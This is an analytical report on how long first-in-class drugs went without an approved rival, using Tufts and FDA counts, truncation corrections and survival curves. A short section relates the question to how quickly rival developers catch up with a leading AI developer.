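# The time between the first drug of a class and its first rival, and what it suggests about AI

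## Drug classes, follow-on drugs and the lag between them

A drug class is a group of drugs that work in the same way and treat mainly the same conditions. The wait between the first drug of a class and its first rival varies widely. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Tagamet, the first of a class of drugs against stomach acid, in August 1977, and its first rival, Zantac, in June 1983, 5.8 years later. The painkiller Celebrex opened another class on the last day of 1998, and Vioxx followed in May 1999, 0.4 years later. DiMasi and Paquette (2004) listed both pairs among 72 classes in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, and found that the median wait in the United States fell from 10.2 years for classes opened in the 1970s to 1.2 years for those opened in the late 1990s.

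The meaning of that fall depends on what the rivals were doing in the meantime. They may have waited for the first drug to prove itself before setting out to copy its approach, or they may have been working on the same idea all along and reached the market second.

### Targets, classes and rivals

A drug's target is the molecule, usually a protein, that the drug acts on to produce its effect. Tagamet and Zantac both block the H2 receptor, a protein through which histamine stimulates the stomach to make acid. Celebrex and Vioxx both inhibit COX-2, an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation.

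DiMasi and Paquette put drugs in one class if they had either a similar chemical structure or the same mechanism of action, and also had the same main uses. Drawing the boundary takes some judgement. Prilosec, approved in 1989, reduces stomach acid as Tagamet does, but it shuts down the pump that releases the acid, so it started a new class. Drugs like these still compete for patients, so a first drug may face competition well before a second drug enters its class. DiMasi and Paquette call their definition conservative for this reason.

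The first-in-class drug is the first of its class to be approved for sale. It is not necessarily the first to be invented or tested in people, since some drugs take longer than others to get through trials. A follow-on drug is any later member of the class with a different active ingredient. Critics of the industry have called these "me-too" drugs since the 1960s because they think the products mostly duplicate existing ones; "follow-on" is a more neutral term. Researchers also use "follow-on" for gradual improvements to an existing compound, according to the think tank ITIF (2025). This report does not count those, because a better version of Tagamet from the same company would not have been a rival to it.

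A follow-on drug also differs from a generic. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, in the same strength and form, and according to the FDA's *Generic Drugs*, its maker need not repeat the clinical trials that established safety and effectiveness. The maker has to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers the same amount of the ingredient to the patient at the same rate. A follow-on drug contains a new molecule, so its maker can't skip those trials. Zantac's ingredient, ranitidine, had to go through its own trials in people even though cimetidine, the ingredient in Tagamet, was already on sale. Every follow-on drug therefore takes years to develop before it is approved, and the approval date alone doesn't show when that work began.

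### From discovery to approval

Development starts with discovery, the search for a molecule that acts on the chosen target and could serve as a medicine. In preclinical work, researchers then test the candidate in cells and animals. Before starting human trials in the United States, a company must file an investigational new drug application (IND). According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the IND contains the animal data, manufacturing information, trial plans and any earlier results in humans. The agency has 30 days to review it and can put the trials on hold, though it rarely does.

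The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* generally divides human testing into three phases. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to people for the first time, usually 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase II, they test whether it works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred. If there is preliminary evidence that it works, they test it in Phase III on several hundred to several thousand people to weigh its benefits against its risks. The company then applies to market the drug, and counts of lags use the date the FDA approves it.

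Paul and colleagues estimated that a drug takes about 14 years on average to go from the start of discovery to launch. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives their breakdown as 4.5 years for discovery, 1 for preclinical work, 6.5 for the three clinical phases together and 1.5 from submission to launch. The data are better for the clinical part. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) used FDA review documents to find a starting date for 405 of the new drugs approved from 2010 to 2020. The median time from the first human trial to approval was 8.3 years, and it stayed stable over the decade. Individual drugs took from under 5 years to over 20. The fastest, the lung cancer drug osimertinib, took 984 days.

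Other estimates vary somewhat with the drugs studied and the method used. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites a figure of about 10.5 years for 2011 to 2020, made up of 2.3 years for Phase I, 3.6 for Phase II, 3.3 for Phase III and 1.3 for the regulatory process. The FDA also runs expedited programmes, for example for drugs that meet an unmet medical need. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* found that, among approvals from 2015 to 2022, clinical development and review took a median of 7.0 years with such a programme and 8.3 years without. All of these figures cover only drugs that succeeded, and so does any measure of the lag, because it requires two approved drugs.

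A rival's ability to react to any of this depends on how much it can see. During discovery, the main public trace is the patent application. The US patent office publishes applications filed from 29 November 2000 onward 18 months after their effective filing date. Europe and Japan were already publishing applications before the US began. The FDA does not disclose that an IND exists unless its existence is already public.

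Phase I drug trials are exempt from the US rules on public registration. For later phases, according to *Trial Reporting in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Zarin, Tse and colleagues, 2016), a sponsor must register the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and report results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. It can delay reporting for up to two more years while it seeks the drug's first approval. A rival can thus learn of a Phase II trial soon after it starts, but may not see the required results until three years after those last data are collected. Zarin and colleagues add that compliance with the reporting rules had been low.

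The marketing application is confidential too. Until recently the FDA did not publish even its rejection letters, a longstanding practice that the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* (2025) describes and defends. In September 2025 the FDA announced that it would release these letters promptly, with trade secrets redacted.

Companies know more about one another than these rules require them to disclose. They often announce good results long before they have to, and several commercial databases track drugs in development; DiMasi and Paquette used four of them. But most of the legal duties to disclose began after the last class in their table opened, in 1998.

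### When is a target validated?

A rival watching the leader mainly wants to know whether the drug's target is validated, meaning that there is good evidence, ideally from human trials, that acting on it treats the disease. Validation is a matter of degree, and a company can decide to compete however strong or weak the evidence is.

The lowest level of evidence comes from experiments in cells and animals, which suggest that the target plays a part in the disease. Such evidence has been a poor predictor of benefit in humans, as *Disease coverage of human genome-wide association studies and pharmaceutical research and development* notes. Human genetics is a better predictor. Some people carry variants of the target's gene that make the protein more or less active, and their health hints at what a drug with the same effect would do.

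*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) used a commercial database of drug programmes to compare how often pairs of a target and a disease got from Phase I to launch, with and without support from human genetics. Pairs with genetic support succeeded 2.6 times as often. That multiplies a low base rate, since only about 10% of clinical programmes end in approval, and the estimate is hard for others to reproduce because the database is proprietary (*ct-validation*). Most of the genetic support was also found only in retrospect. For example, genetic studies confirmed the target of statins, the cholesterol drugs, after the drugs had been developed (*Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*). Genetic evidence therefore cannot have prompted the rivals to most of the drugs in a historical count of lags.

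Proof of concept, the first convincing sign in patients that a drug works, usually comes from a Phase II trial. The FDA estimates that roughly 70% of drugs get through Phase I, 33% through Phase II and 25 to 30% through Phase III. At those rates, a drug's chance of getting through all three phases rises from about one in fifteen when it enters human trials to at least one in four once it has passed Phase II.

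A rival with a different molecule for the same target learns something from the leader's success, though less than the leader does. Roughly half of drug failures are due to lack of efficacy and a quarter to lack of safety, and a safety problem may come from one molecule rather than from the target. DiMasi and Paquette point out that drugs can fail even in classes where others have succeeded, and that an approved drug occasionally turns out to have problems that force it off the market.

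### Two accounts of the lag

The lag is the time from approval of the first drug in a class to approval of the second. If company A finishes first and company B second, it has two parts:

lag = (B's start − A's start) + (B's development time − A's development time)

In the imitation account, company B starts developing its drug only after company A's drug has proved itself. If B waits until A's drug is approved, the lag is B's entire development time. In the development race account, several companies work in parallel before any has succeeded, and the first to finish has the first-in-class drug. If A and B start together, the lag is only the difference between their development times. Formal models treat these times as random but use the same arithmetic.

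With the average stage lengths given above, and on the assumption that both drugs take equally long, the lag depends only on when B enters human trials:

| B's drug enters human trials | Lag |
|---|---|
| on the same day as A's | 0 years |
| when A completes Phase I | 2.3 years |
| when A completes Phase II (proof of concept) | 5.9 years |
| when A wins approval | 10.5 years |

The last figure would be 8.3 years using Brown and colleagues' median. If B still has to find a molecule when it decides, discovery and preclinical work add about five more years.

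The 5.8 years between Tagamet and Zantac are consistent with the third row, in which the rival moved at proof of concept, but they don't prove it, because some drugs take longer to develop than others. Among the recent approvals without an expedited programme, a quarter took less than 6.5 years and a quarter took more than 11.4. Two companies could therefore start on the same day and finish almost five years apart. When the lag is several years, the rival may have started at proof of concept or at the same time as the first company, and only records of when it began work can show which.

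Very short lags are more informative. Even at osimertinib's record pace, a rival that began human trials on the day the leader was approved would be approved 2.7 years later. The FDA approved Vioxx 140 days after Celebrex. Its goal for its faster, priority reviews is six months, so it very probably already had the Vioxx application when it approved Celebrex.

### The same question about AI

People who study AI ask how long a leading developer stays without a rival, and for them more than market share is at stake. The lag in AI is the time from one developer reaching a capability to a second developer reaching it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale observes that much thinking about AI policy assumes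 that a big enough lead in AI could give one actor such an advantage. The lead required is very large, and what counts as enough changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. A developer has little time to gain this advantage if its rivals catch up within weeks, and far more if they take years. How long they take depends in part on whether they are already building the same thing or are waiting to see whether it works.

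## The 2004 count of approval dates

The fall from 10.2 years to 1.2 comes from a list of approval dates that DiMasi and Paquette compiled at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which keeps databases of new US drugs. They searched for classes whose first drug won approval between 1960 and 1998, and followed each class through 2003. They found 72 classes with at least one rival, and 235 follow-on drugs across those classes. Of the 72 classes, 69% had four drugs or fewer, and the largest had 16.

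DiMasi and Paquette excluded diagnostic drugs and new salts, esters or formulations of existing drugs. They also dropped a small number of classes in which one company sold every drug. A class with no second drug by the end of 2003 has no lag to measure, so it is not on the list either. The count therefore shows how long rivals took to arrive, but not how often no rival arrived.

The classes that gained rivals were mostly promising markets. The FDA had given 80% of the first drugs a priority rating, meaning that it expected them to improve on existing treatment. Only seven were orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases and whose small markets seldom support several similar products. About a third of the follow-on drugs also received a priority rating, so the FDA expected them to improve on what was already for sale.

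### The wait by cohort

The dates on the list give the following waits for each cohort, without two outliers from the 1970s.

| First drug approved | Classes | Median lag (years) | Mean lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 9 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1970s | 9 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 1980–84 | 5 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| 1985–89 | 14 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 1990–94 | 15 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 1995–98 | 18 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The usual summary starts from the 1970s, when the median wait peaked at 10.2 years. Measured from the 1960s, the drop is still large, from 7.2 years to 1.2. The early medians are also fragile because they are based on so few classes. The 1970s median is the wait of a single class, the platinum cancer drugs, and the next shorter wait in that cohort is Tagamet's 5.8 years. Without one of the classes that had a longer wait than the platinum drugs, the median would be 8.0 years.

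The two outliers are the antibiotic rifampin, which had no rival for 21.6 years, and the breast cancer drug tamoxifen, which had none for 19.4 years. Including them raises both the mean and the median for the 1970s to about 10.5 years, so leaving them out made the fall look slightly smaller.

The individual waits show the change more clearly than the averages do. Of the 20 classes opened in the 1960s and 1970s, including outliers, 11 had no second drug for more than ten years, and only two had one within a year. Of the 18 classes opened in 1995–98, nine had a second drug within a year. The FDA approved two fertility drugs, Gonal-F and Follistim, on the same day in September 1997, so calling either one the first is arbitrary.

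DiMasi and Paquette tested the cohorts' means and medians separately, and found that chance would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand times if the cohorts were really alike.

The 2004 paper also reports regressions, which fit a straight line to the wait in each class against the year of its first approval. The line falls by 2.0 to 3.8 years per decade, depending mostly on the starting year. Lines that begin in 1960 fall by about 2 years per decade, and lines that begin in 1970, when the wait peaked, fall by almost 4. Dropping the most recent classes, those of 1995–98, changes the slope very little.

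However, the line accounts for only 15% to 36% of the variation in waits (an R-squared of 0.15 to 0.36), so most of the difference between classes doesn't come from a steady trend over time. Lasix, a diuretic approved in 1966, had a rival after little more than six months, while Flolan, approved in 1995, had none for 6.7 years. The line also can't be extended into later decades, because the steepest version fitted to all the data from 1970 to 1998 reaches a wait of zero in about 2001, and a wait can't be negative.

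Third and fourth drugs also came faster. The median time between the second and third drugs in a class was 16.1 years for classes opened in the 1960s, 4.2 for the 1970s, 3.4 for the 1980s and 1.7 for the 1990s. Between the third and fourth drugs, it fell from 5.1 years to 0.9 over the same period. Neither series peaks in the 1970s. But only 22 of the 33 classes from the 1990s had a third drug by the end of 2003, so these figures leave out the slower ones.

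The time before a first rival arrives has also shortened for products other than drugs. DiMasi and Paquette cite work by the economists Agarwal and Gort on 46 innovations across many US industries. The mean time before the first competitor entered fell from about 33 years around 1900 to a little less than 3.5 years for 1967–86.

### Had the recent classes been watched long enough?

Truncation, the same problem of missing slow rivals, could affect the wait for the second drug. By the end of 2003, a class opened in 1970 had been on the market for more than 30 years, but a class opened in late 1998 had been there for only five. An eight-year wait in the 1970s was therefore counted, but a rival that followed a 1998 drug in 2006 came too late for the list.

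DiMasi and Paquette gave two answers. The first is about incentives. A new drug reaches the market with an average of 11 to 12 years of patent protection left, after which cheap generic copies appear. A company that still has no competing drug after five to nine years has little reason to spend heavily on one, especially as a newer and better class may be coming.

For their second answer, they took the drugs approved in 1995–98 that had no rival yet and searched commercial databases for similar drugs in human trials. They found potential rivals for only five, three of which were orphan drugs. Given how often drugs fail in development, some of these rivals would probably never reach the market.

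If all five of these gained a rival after 2003, each would have a lag of at least five years. Adding those lags to the 18 already in the cohort would raise the median from 1.2 years to 1.7 and the mean from 1.8 to at least 2.5. So if the search was thorough, the median would still have fallen with these late rivals included. But the search could only find drugs that had already entered human trials, and a recount that follows every cohort for the same number of years is a stricter test.

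### Which drugs belong together

Every lag on the list also depends on a judgment about which drug was second in its class, and some of these judgments are debatable.

One concerns Accolate (zafirlukast), an asthma drug that the FDA approved in September 1996. DiMasi and Paquette count Zyflo (zileuton), approved 0.2 years later, as its first rival. Both drugs counter leukotrienes, substances that contribute to asthma, but Accolate blocks the receptor that leukotrienes act on, while Zyflo blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make them. *Leukotriene Inhibitors in the Treatment of Allergy and Asthma* lists Zyflo as the only drug of its kind. When Singulair (montelukast) arrived, Elliott and Chan (1998), in *Montelukast Sodium Tablets for Asthma*, described it as the second drug to block the receptor and the third against leukotrienes.

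Under the narrower definition, Singulair is Accolate's first rival. Nevada Medicaid's *Leukotriene Modifiers* (2017) dates Singulair's approval to February 1998, which makes the lag 1.4 years. That one change raises the median for 1995–98 from 1.2 to 1.5 years. Zyflo would have no rival in its class and would drop out of the count.

The case of Eulexin (flutamide), a prostate cancer drug approved in January 1989, is harder to defend. Its rival on the list is Proscar (finasteride), approved 3.4 years later. Eulexin blocks the receptor for male hormones. Proscar, as the Indian Health Service's *5-Alpha Reductase Inhibitors* (2011) explains, inhibits an enzyme that converts testosterone into a more active hormone, and doctors use it mainly for benign enlargement of the prostate. The class name, "nonsteroidal anti-androgen", doesn't fit Proscar, whose molecule is a modified steroid.

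Casodex (bicalutamide) is a more natural rival to Eulexin (flutamide), since The Medical Letter's *Bicalutamide for Prostate Cancer* calls the two drugs similar. The FDA first approved Casodex in October 1995, according to *Bicalutamide (Casodex)*, which makes Eulexin's lag 6.7 years. Proscar then becomes the first drug in a separate class. Its first rival was Avodart (dutasteride), and the approval dates in *Comparing Avodart vs Proscar* are 9.4 years apart. That would be the longest wait among the classes of 1990–94.

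Four other pairs do not contain a follow-on drug in the strict sense, because the list gives the same active ingredient for both products. The ingredients are insulin, the clotting protein Factor VIII, alpha-1-proteinase inhibitor and glucagon. These are biological products whose makers were real rivals but were not looking for a new molecule. The lags range from 0.2 years for glucagon to 15.1 years for alpha-1-proteinase inhibitor, so removing these pairs does not shift all the cohorts in the same direction.

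These choices matter most for the latest cohort, because its waits are short. If Singulair replaces Zyflo, glucagon drops out, and all five possible late rivals arrive, the median for 1995–98 becomes 2.0 years, well above 1.2 but still far below the 7.2 years of the 1960s.

Defining classes more narrowly does not always lengthen the wait for a first rival. If a drug's listed rival is moved to another class, the drug's own wait can only grow, but the rival may become the first drug in its new class and soon face a rival there. For example, DiMasi and Paquette treat the beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, as one class, with a lag of 10.7 years between Inderal and Lopressor. An earlier British count split them in two, by whether they act mainly on the heart, and found lags of 4.9 and 0.1 years.

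### Two smaller counts

The economists Adrian Towse and Trevor Leighton made that British count in the Office of Health Economics' *Risk and Return* (1999). They were mainly interested in prices, and included only oral drugs, in 19 classes that had at least one follower. The mean wait for the second drug was 6.5 years for classes opened in the 1960s, 2.5 for the 1970s, 4.0 for the 1980s and 2.0 for the 1990s. Without the antiviral Zovirax, which had no rival for 12.3 years, the mean for the 1980s was 2.6.

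The waits became shorter in Britain too, but most of the drop came a decade earlier than in the American data, and there was no peak in the 1970s. That difference matters little, since only two British classes date from the 1970s.

Individual drugs make a better comparison. Nine pairs appear in both lists with the same first and second drug. In six, the rival followed sooner in Britain, by 0.8 to 2.0 years, and in two the lags were equal. In the ninth, the lag was 10.3 years in Britain and 0.4 years in the United States. The heart drug verapamil went on sale in Britain in 1967 and its rival nifedipine in 1977, while the FDA approved both in the second half of 1981.

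The makers of nifedipine must have developed it before the FDA approved verapamil. But verapamil had by then been on sale abroad for 14 years, and they could have learned a good deal from it. A lag of a few months in one country therefore doesn't show that work on the rival began before the first drug had proved successful elsewhere.

Even the first drug in a class can differ from country to country. In the United States, Prozac was the first of its class of antidepressants, and Zoloft came 4.0 years later. In Britain, Faverin (fluvoxamine) was first, and Prozac followed after two years.

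The other early count is even smaller, with ten first-in-class drugs and their rivals. It comes from a chart by the investment bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, which Kettler (1998) reproduced in *Competition Through Innovation, Innovation Through Competition*. The wait for a rival falls from 10 years for Inderal, introduced in 1968, to a few months for the HIV drug Invirase in 1995, and never rises in between. DiMasi and Paquette objected that nothing indicated the drugs were a comprehensive or random sample. All ten pairs also appear on DiMasi and Paquette's own list of 72, where the waits are far more scattered. The chart is therefore a selection from the same evidence and adds no independent support for the trend.

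### Who paid for the counts

The pharmaceutical industry has helped fund the organisations behind all of this work. According to Tufts CSDD's *Financial Disclosure*, private-sector grants cover about 55% of the center's operating expenses in a given year and public-sector grants cover 45%. These figures are current, and the mix may have differed in 2004. The funders include drug companies and trade associations. The center states that its director and faculty set the research agenda independently. The Office of Health Economics, which published both of the smaller counts, receives an annual grant from the British industry's trade association, and the drug company Bayer supported Kettler's paper.

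The drug industry had a stake in the result. Critics wanted regulators to demand that a new drug prove itself against existing drugs of the same type before approval, and DiMasi and Paquette used their findings to argue against such a rule. If most follow-on drugs were already in development before the first approval, they are harder to dismiss as copies. The approval dates leave little room for bias, because the paper prints all 72 pairs and anyone can check them, regroup the classes and recalculate the medians. Readers can't do the same with its evidence on when the rivals began work, because it gives only percentages for each cohort.

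## Later counts and the classes that never gained a rival

The Tufts center has repeated its count several times since 2004, and every later median is longer than the 1.2 years it found for classes opened in 1995–98. Researchers at the FDA have made their own count. They included the first-in-class drugs that never gained a rival, which the Tufts lists leave out, and found that these are the majority.

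### The Tufts counts after 2004

In September 2009 the center announced a median lag of 2.5 years for classes opened in the early 2000s. Tufts CSDD (2009) rightly called this a dramatic fall from the 10.2 years of the 1970s, but did not mention that it was twice the figure for the late 1990s.

The next count covered 40 classes that opened between 1998 and 2011 and had at least one rival. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, the median lag fell from 4.7 years for classes that opened in 1998–2004 to 2.3 years for those that opened in 2005–2011. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, reported a median of 2.7 years for the whole period. DiMasi and Chakravarthy (2016), in *Competitive Development in Pharmacologic Classes*, found the same median in a set of 43 classes.

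| First drug approved | Year of count | Median lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 2004 | 10.2 |
| 1995–98 | 2004 | 1.2 |
| Early 2000s | 2009 | 2.5 |
| 1998–2004 | 2015 | 4.7 |
| 2005–2011 | 2015 | 2.3 |

At face value, the wait nearly quadrupled after the late 1990s, to 4.7 years in 1998–2004, and then fell by 51% in 2005–2011. That drop looks large because it is measured from the 4.7-year wait. The wait in 2005–2011 was still almost twice as long as in 1995–98.

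The 4.7-year figure is also more surprising than it looks, because the period it covers begins in 1998. Six classes on the 2004 list opened that year, and five had a second drug in less than three years. If the later count kept those six, the classes opened from 1999 to 2004 must typically have waited even longer than 4.7 years. But the center may have defined some classes differently the second time, so comparisons between its counts are rough.

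The newer classes are also smaller. The 40 classes contained 108 drugs, an average of 2.7 each, compared with 4.3 on the 2004 list. Some will have grown since, because many were only a few years old.

Applied Clinical Trials adds that three out of four second drugs won approval within 3.7 years, and a quarter in less than six months, but it doesn't give the period. The 3.7-year figure fits the 2005–2011 classes, whose median wait was 2.3 years, much more easily than it fits all 40 classes. It can't describe the 1998–2004 classes alone, since half of them waited 4.7 years or more. If it covers all 40, no more than ten classes waited longer than 3.7 years. At least half of the 1998–2004 classes did, so there could be at most 20 of them, and if there were 20, no class from 2005–2011 could have waited that long.

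Even then, the 3.7 years partly reflects when the counting stopped. Mezher refers to products on the market by 2014, which suggests that the center followed the classes until about then. A class opened in 1998 would have had about 16 years to gain a rival, but one opened in late 2011 would have been counted only if its rival arrived within about three years. Some of the halving between the two periods would therefore have appeared even if rivals had not sped up.

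### What truncation does to a median

The same bias affects the 2004 count, and its own dates show how large the bias can be. If DiMasi and Paquette had compiled their list at the end of 1984, five years after the 1970s ended, it would have included only five of that decade's 11 classes, with a median lag of 5.4 years. The other six had no second drug yet. By the end of 2003 all six had one, and the median for the decade, outliers included, had risen to about 10.5 years. The classes of 1995–98 were as young in 2003 as the 1970s classes were in 1984.

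Waits in the recent cohorts seem to have lengthened in later counts. For classes opened in the 1990s, the median time between the third and fourth drugs was 0.9 years in a 2004 count and 1.3 years in Tufts CSDD's 2009 count, while the figure for the 1960s was still 5.1 years. The median wait for a second drug in the early 2000s rose from 2.5 years in the 2009 count to 4.7 in the 2015 count, although the periods don't match exactly.

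Neither comparison proves that truncation caused the change, because the center may have added or regrouped classes. But waits of nearly five years were typical in the next cohort, whereas DiMasi and Paquette had argued that any rivals arriving after 2003 would be few and unusually slow.

A simple remedy is to give every class the same five years to gain a rival, since even the newest class on the 2004 list had that long. The table below, recalculated from the published dates, counts a second drug only if it was approved within five years of the first.

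| First drug approved | Classes on the list | Second drug within five years | Median lag of those (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 9 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 1970s | 11 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 1980–84 | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 1985–89 | 14 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1990–94 | 15 | 13 | 2.8 |
| 1995–98 | 18 | 16 | 0.9 |

The long decline in the median disappears among classes that gained a rival within five years. Their typical wait rose until the late 1980s and then fell, and only the last cohort's wait is clearly shorter than in the 1960s. Part of the drop from 10.2 years to 1.2 therefore occurred because the early cohorts had more time to gain a rival.

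The real fall may have been larger than the drop from 2.2 years to 0.9, because a five-year window leaves out longer waits in every cohort and can't show a median above five years. Classes opened before 1995 allow a nine-year window, which gives medians of 1.6 years for the 1960s, 4.5 for the 1970s, 7.2 for 1980–84, 3.8 for 1985–89 and 3.0 for 1990–94. The early figures rest on four or five classes each, but the medians suggest that waits shortened between the early 1980s and the early 1990s even when classes are observed for the same length of time.

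The share of classes with a quick rival changed much more, rising from 6 of 20 in the 1960s and 1970s to 16 of 18 in 1995–98. These shares also need correcting, because the list omits the slow classes of the late 1990s. Adding the five late rivals that DiMasi and Paquette thought possible would lower the last share to 16 of 23, and including classes that never gain a rival would lower it further.

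The number of quick rivals does not depend on which slow classes are on the list. Six classes opened in the 1960s and 1970s had a second drug within five years, or about one every three years. Among classes opened in 1995–98, 16 did, or four a year. Companies would have had to open new classes about 13 times as fast for that alone to explain the increase. So quick rivals became much more common between the 1970s and the late 1990s, regardless of how the median changed.

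The 2004 list could not include one class of cancer drugs. The FDA approved Rituxan (rituximab), an antibody that binds to a protein called CD20 on certain blood cells, in November 1997. It approved the next nonradioactive antibody to CD20, Arzerra (ofatumumab), in October 2009, almost 12 years later. Adding this class would raise the 1995–98 median from 1.2 years to 1.6. As with the asthma and prostate drugs, the lag depends on how the class is defined. In 2002 and 2003 the FDA approved two antibodies that carry a radioactive substance to CD20, and counting them in the same class would shorten the lag to a little over four years.

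### First drugs with no rival

Three FDA researchers, Lanthier, Kerr and Miller (2019), avoided part of this problem in *An Analysis of Follow-On Development in New Drug Classes, January 1986-June 2018* by starting from the first-in-class drugs that the agency approved in that period. Nearly two-thirds of these drugs had no follow-on drug. Follow-on drugs were less common and arrived more slowly in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and fewer classes gained several competitors.

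The two-thirds figure is inflated by truncation, because a class opened in early 2018 had only months to gain a rival. Measuring every class over the same length of time avoids this problem. Gottlieb (2018), then the FDA's commissioner, gave some figures of this kind in *FDA's Comprehensive Effort to Advance New Innovations*, the year before the paper came out. They come from an agency analysis that he said would soon appear in full, very probably the one reported in the paper.

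Of the first-in-class drugs for common conditions that the FDA approved from 1991 to 2000, 41% had a competitor in their class within five years, compared with 18% of those approved from 2001 to 2010. Nearly a quarter of the older group had a competitor within two years, while only 22% of the newer group had one after seven years. Among orphan drugs for diseases other than cancer, the share with a competitor within five years fell from 26% to 13%.

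Even the youngest drugs in these groups had been on sale for more than seven years when Gottlieb wrote, so truncation can't explain why rivals were rarer in the later decade.

The 41% also shows how much the Tufts lists leave out. On the 2004 list, 29 of the 33 classes opened in the 1990s (88%) had a second drug within five years. The FDA researchers may define classes a little differently, and their decade starts and ends later, but most of the gap must come from first drugs that the Tufts list omits because no second drug followed them.

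The Tufts and FDA results conflict less than they seem to, because a median taken only over classes with rivals can fall while rivals become less common. Suppose 40 of 100 new classes gain a rival in one decade, after a median of three years, and 20 of 100 do so in the next, after a median of two. A Tufts-style count would show faster competition, even though a first drug had become less likely to gain a rival. Both sets of figures also show that competition slowed after the 1990s, since the Tufts median for 1998–2004 is far above the one for 1995–98. They may differ for the years after 2005, but the FDA figures can't settle that because they group 2001–2010 together.

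### Why rivals became rarer

Lanthier and colleagues think the slowdown probably happened because companies turned more towards rare diseases and because insurers and other payers became less willing to pay for a drug with no clear advantage over existing ones.

A shift towards rare diseases can't be the whole explanation, because in Gottlieb's figures the share of classes with a quick rival fell by half or more among both orphan drugs and other drugs. A change in the mix alone would have left the share within each group the same. The share for common conditions also fell from 41% to 18%, a larger drop than the 1990s gap between common conditions (41%) and rare ones (26%). The shift could still have had an indirect effect, if companies funded their work on rare diseases by dropping follow-on drugs for common ones.

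Pressure from payers is harder to assess, because researchers have used it to explain both trends. DiMasi and Paquette thought it had helped rivals arrive sooner in the 1990s. American insurers were trying to hold down costs, so they were more willing to switch from the first drug to a cheaper one in the same class, which weakened the first drug's advantage. With several similar drugs to choose from, insurers could also demand larger rebates. Both effects may be real. An insurer that makes two similar drugs compete on price gives the second a way into the market, but also lowers the likely price of a third or fourth, and perhaps eventually of a second. Neither group of researchers tested its explanation against the alternatives.

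Gottlieb added his own explanation, that trials are harder to run once a treatment exists. A company testing the first drug for a serious disease can compare it with a placebo. Once that drug is on sale, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, and if the disease is rare, there may be too few patients left to recruit. On this view, the first company's success makes it harder for a second company to test its drug, at least if the second has not yet run its trials. Gottlieb was arguing for new trial designs at the time, so the explanation suited his case, and he said that the causes were complex.

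### A measure that counts every class

The Tufts lists leave out drug classes that have no rival yet, which statisticians call truncation. If someone added the first drug in each of those classes, with the date on which observation stopped, the lists would be censored instead, meaning they would record that each unfinished wait has lasted at least a certain number of years. A survival curve, a standard method for data that include unfinished waits, could then use every class.

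A survival curve shows the share of classes that still have no rival a given number of years after the first approval. For each year, take the number of classes that began it without a rival and that someone was still observing, n, and the number of those that gained a rival during the year, d. The share without a rival after t years is then

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Suppose that 100 classes open and ten gain a rival in their first year, so the curve falls to 0.90. Another 20 are so recent that they have been observed for only one year. That leaves 70 for the second year, and if seven of these gain a rival, the curve falls to 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. The 20 recent classes count in the first year and then drop out of the calculation, without being treated as classes that will never have a rival.

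Gottlieb's percentages are points on such curves. For common conditions, the curve for 1991–2000 is at about 0.76 after two years and 0.59 after five. The curve for 2001–2010 is at 0.82 after five years and 0.78 after seven. The median lag is the point where a curve crosses 0.5, and neither curve has fallen that far. The median wait for a rival across all classes was therefore more than five years in the 1990s and more than seven in the 2000s, if half of the classes ever gain one. The Tufts medians for classes opened in the 1990s, 3.0 years and 1.2 years, describe only the minority with a rival.

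The method assumes that the later years of recent classes will resemble those of older classes. This is wrong if rivals are becoming rarer, so each period needs a separate curve. The analyst must also decide how to treat a first drug that leaves the market before any rival arrives. And a curve does not show whether a class has no rival because other companies never tried or because they tried and failed, which matters a great deal for a question about races.

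Lanthier and colleagues' data end in June 2018, but at least some of the data needed for a longer curve exist. Okuyama (2023), in *Chronological Analysis of First-in-Class Drugs Approved from 2011 to 2022*, studied the targets, molecule types and originators of the first-in-class drugs that the FDA approved over those 12 years. Adding the date of the second drug in each class, where there is one, would extend the record by more than four years.

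### Crowded targets and Chinese drugs

More recent data, on drugs still in development, suggest at first sight that rivals are arriving faster than ever. By the end of 2024, companies had about 21,000 drugs in preclinical or clinical development, almost twice as many as in 2015. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* examined the roughly 10,000 with a known target. Some of these drugs act on more than one target, so they formed 13,600 drug-target pairs, about a quarter of which involved just 37 targets. There were 208 drugs aimed at the GLP-1 receptor, the target of the new weight-loss drugs, and 81 aimed at CD20, the target of Rituxan, which had gone a long time without a close rival.

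Those 37 were only 2% of the targets in development, while 83% of targets had fewer than ten drugs each, including drugs that companies had not yet tested in people. Few drugs survive development, so a target with a handful of candidates may well end up with only one approved drug.

The chance that a first drug gets a rival depends heavily on the number of candidates. A rough calculation assumes that each has a 10% chance of approval, about the average for drugs entering human trials, and that they succeed or fail independently. If five companies are working on a target and at least one succeeds, the chance that another does too is 20%. With ten companies it is 41%, and with 50 it is 97%. In reality the outcomes are linked, since one drug's success suggests that the target is sound and more companies may then join in, which raises the chance of a second drug. Counting preclinical candidates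 lowers that chance because they fail more often. Still, many first drugs could be left without a rival even if companies were working in parallel on most new targets.

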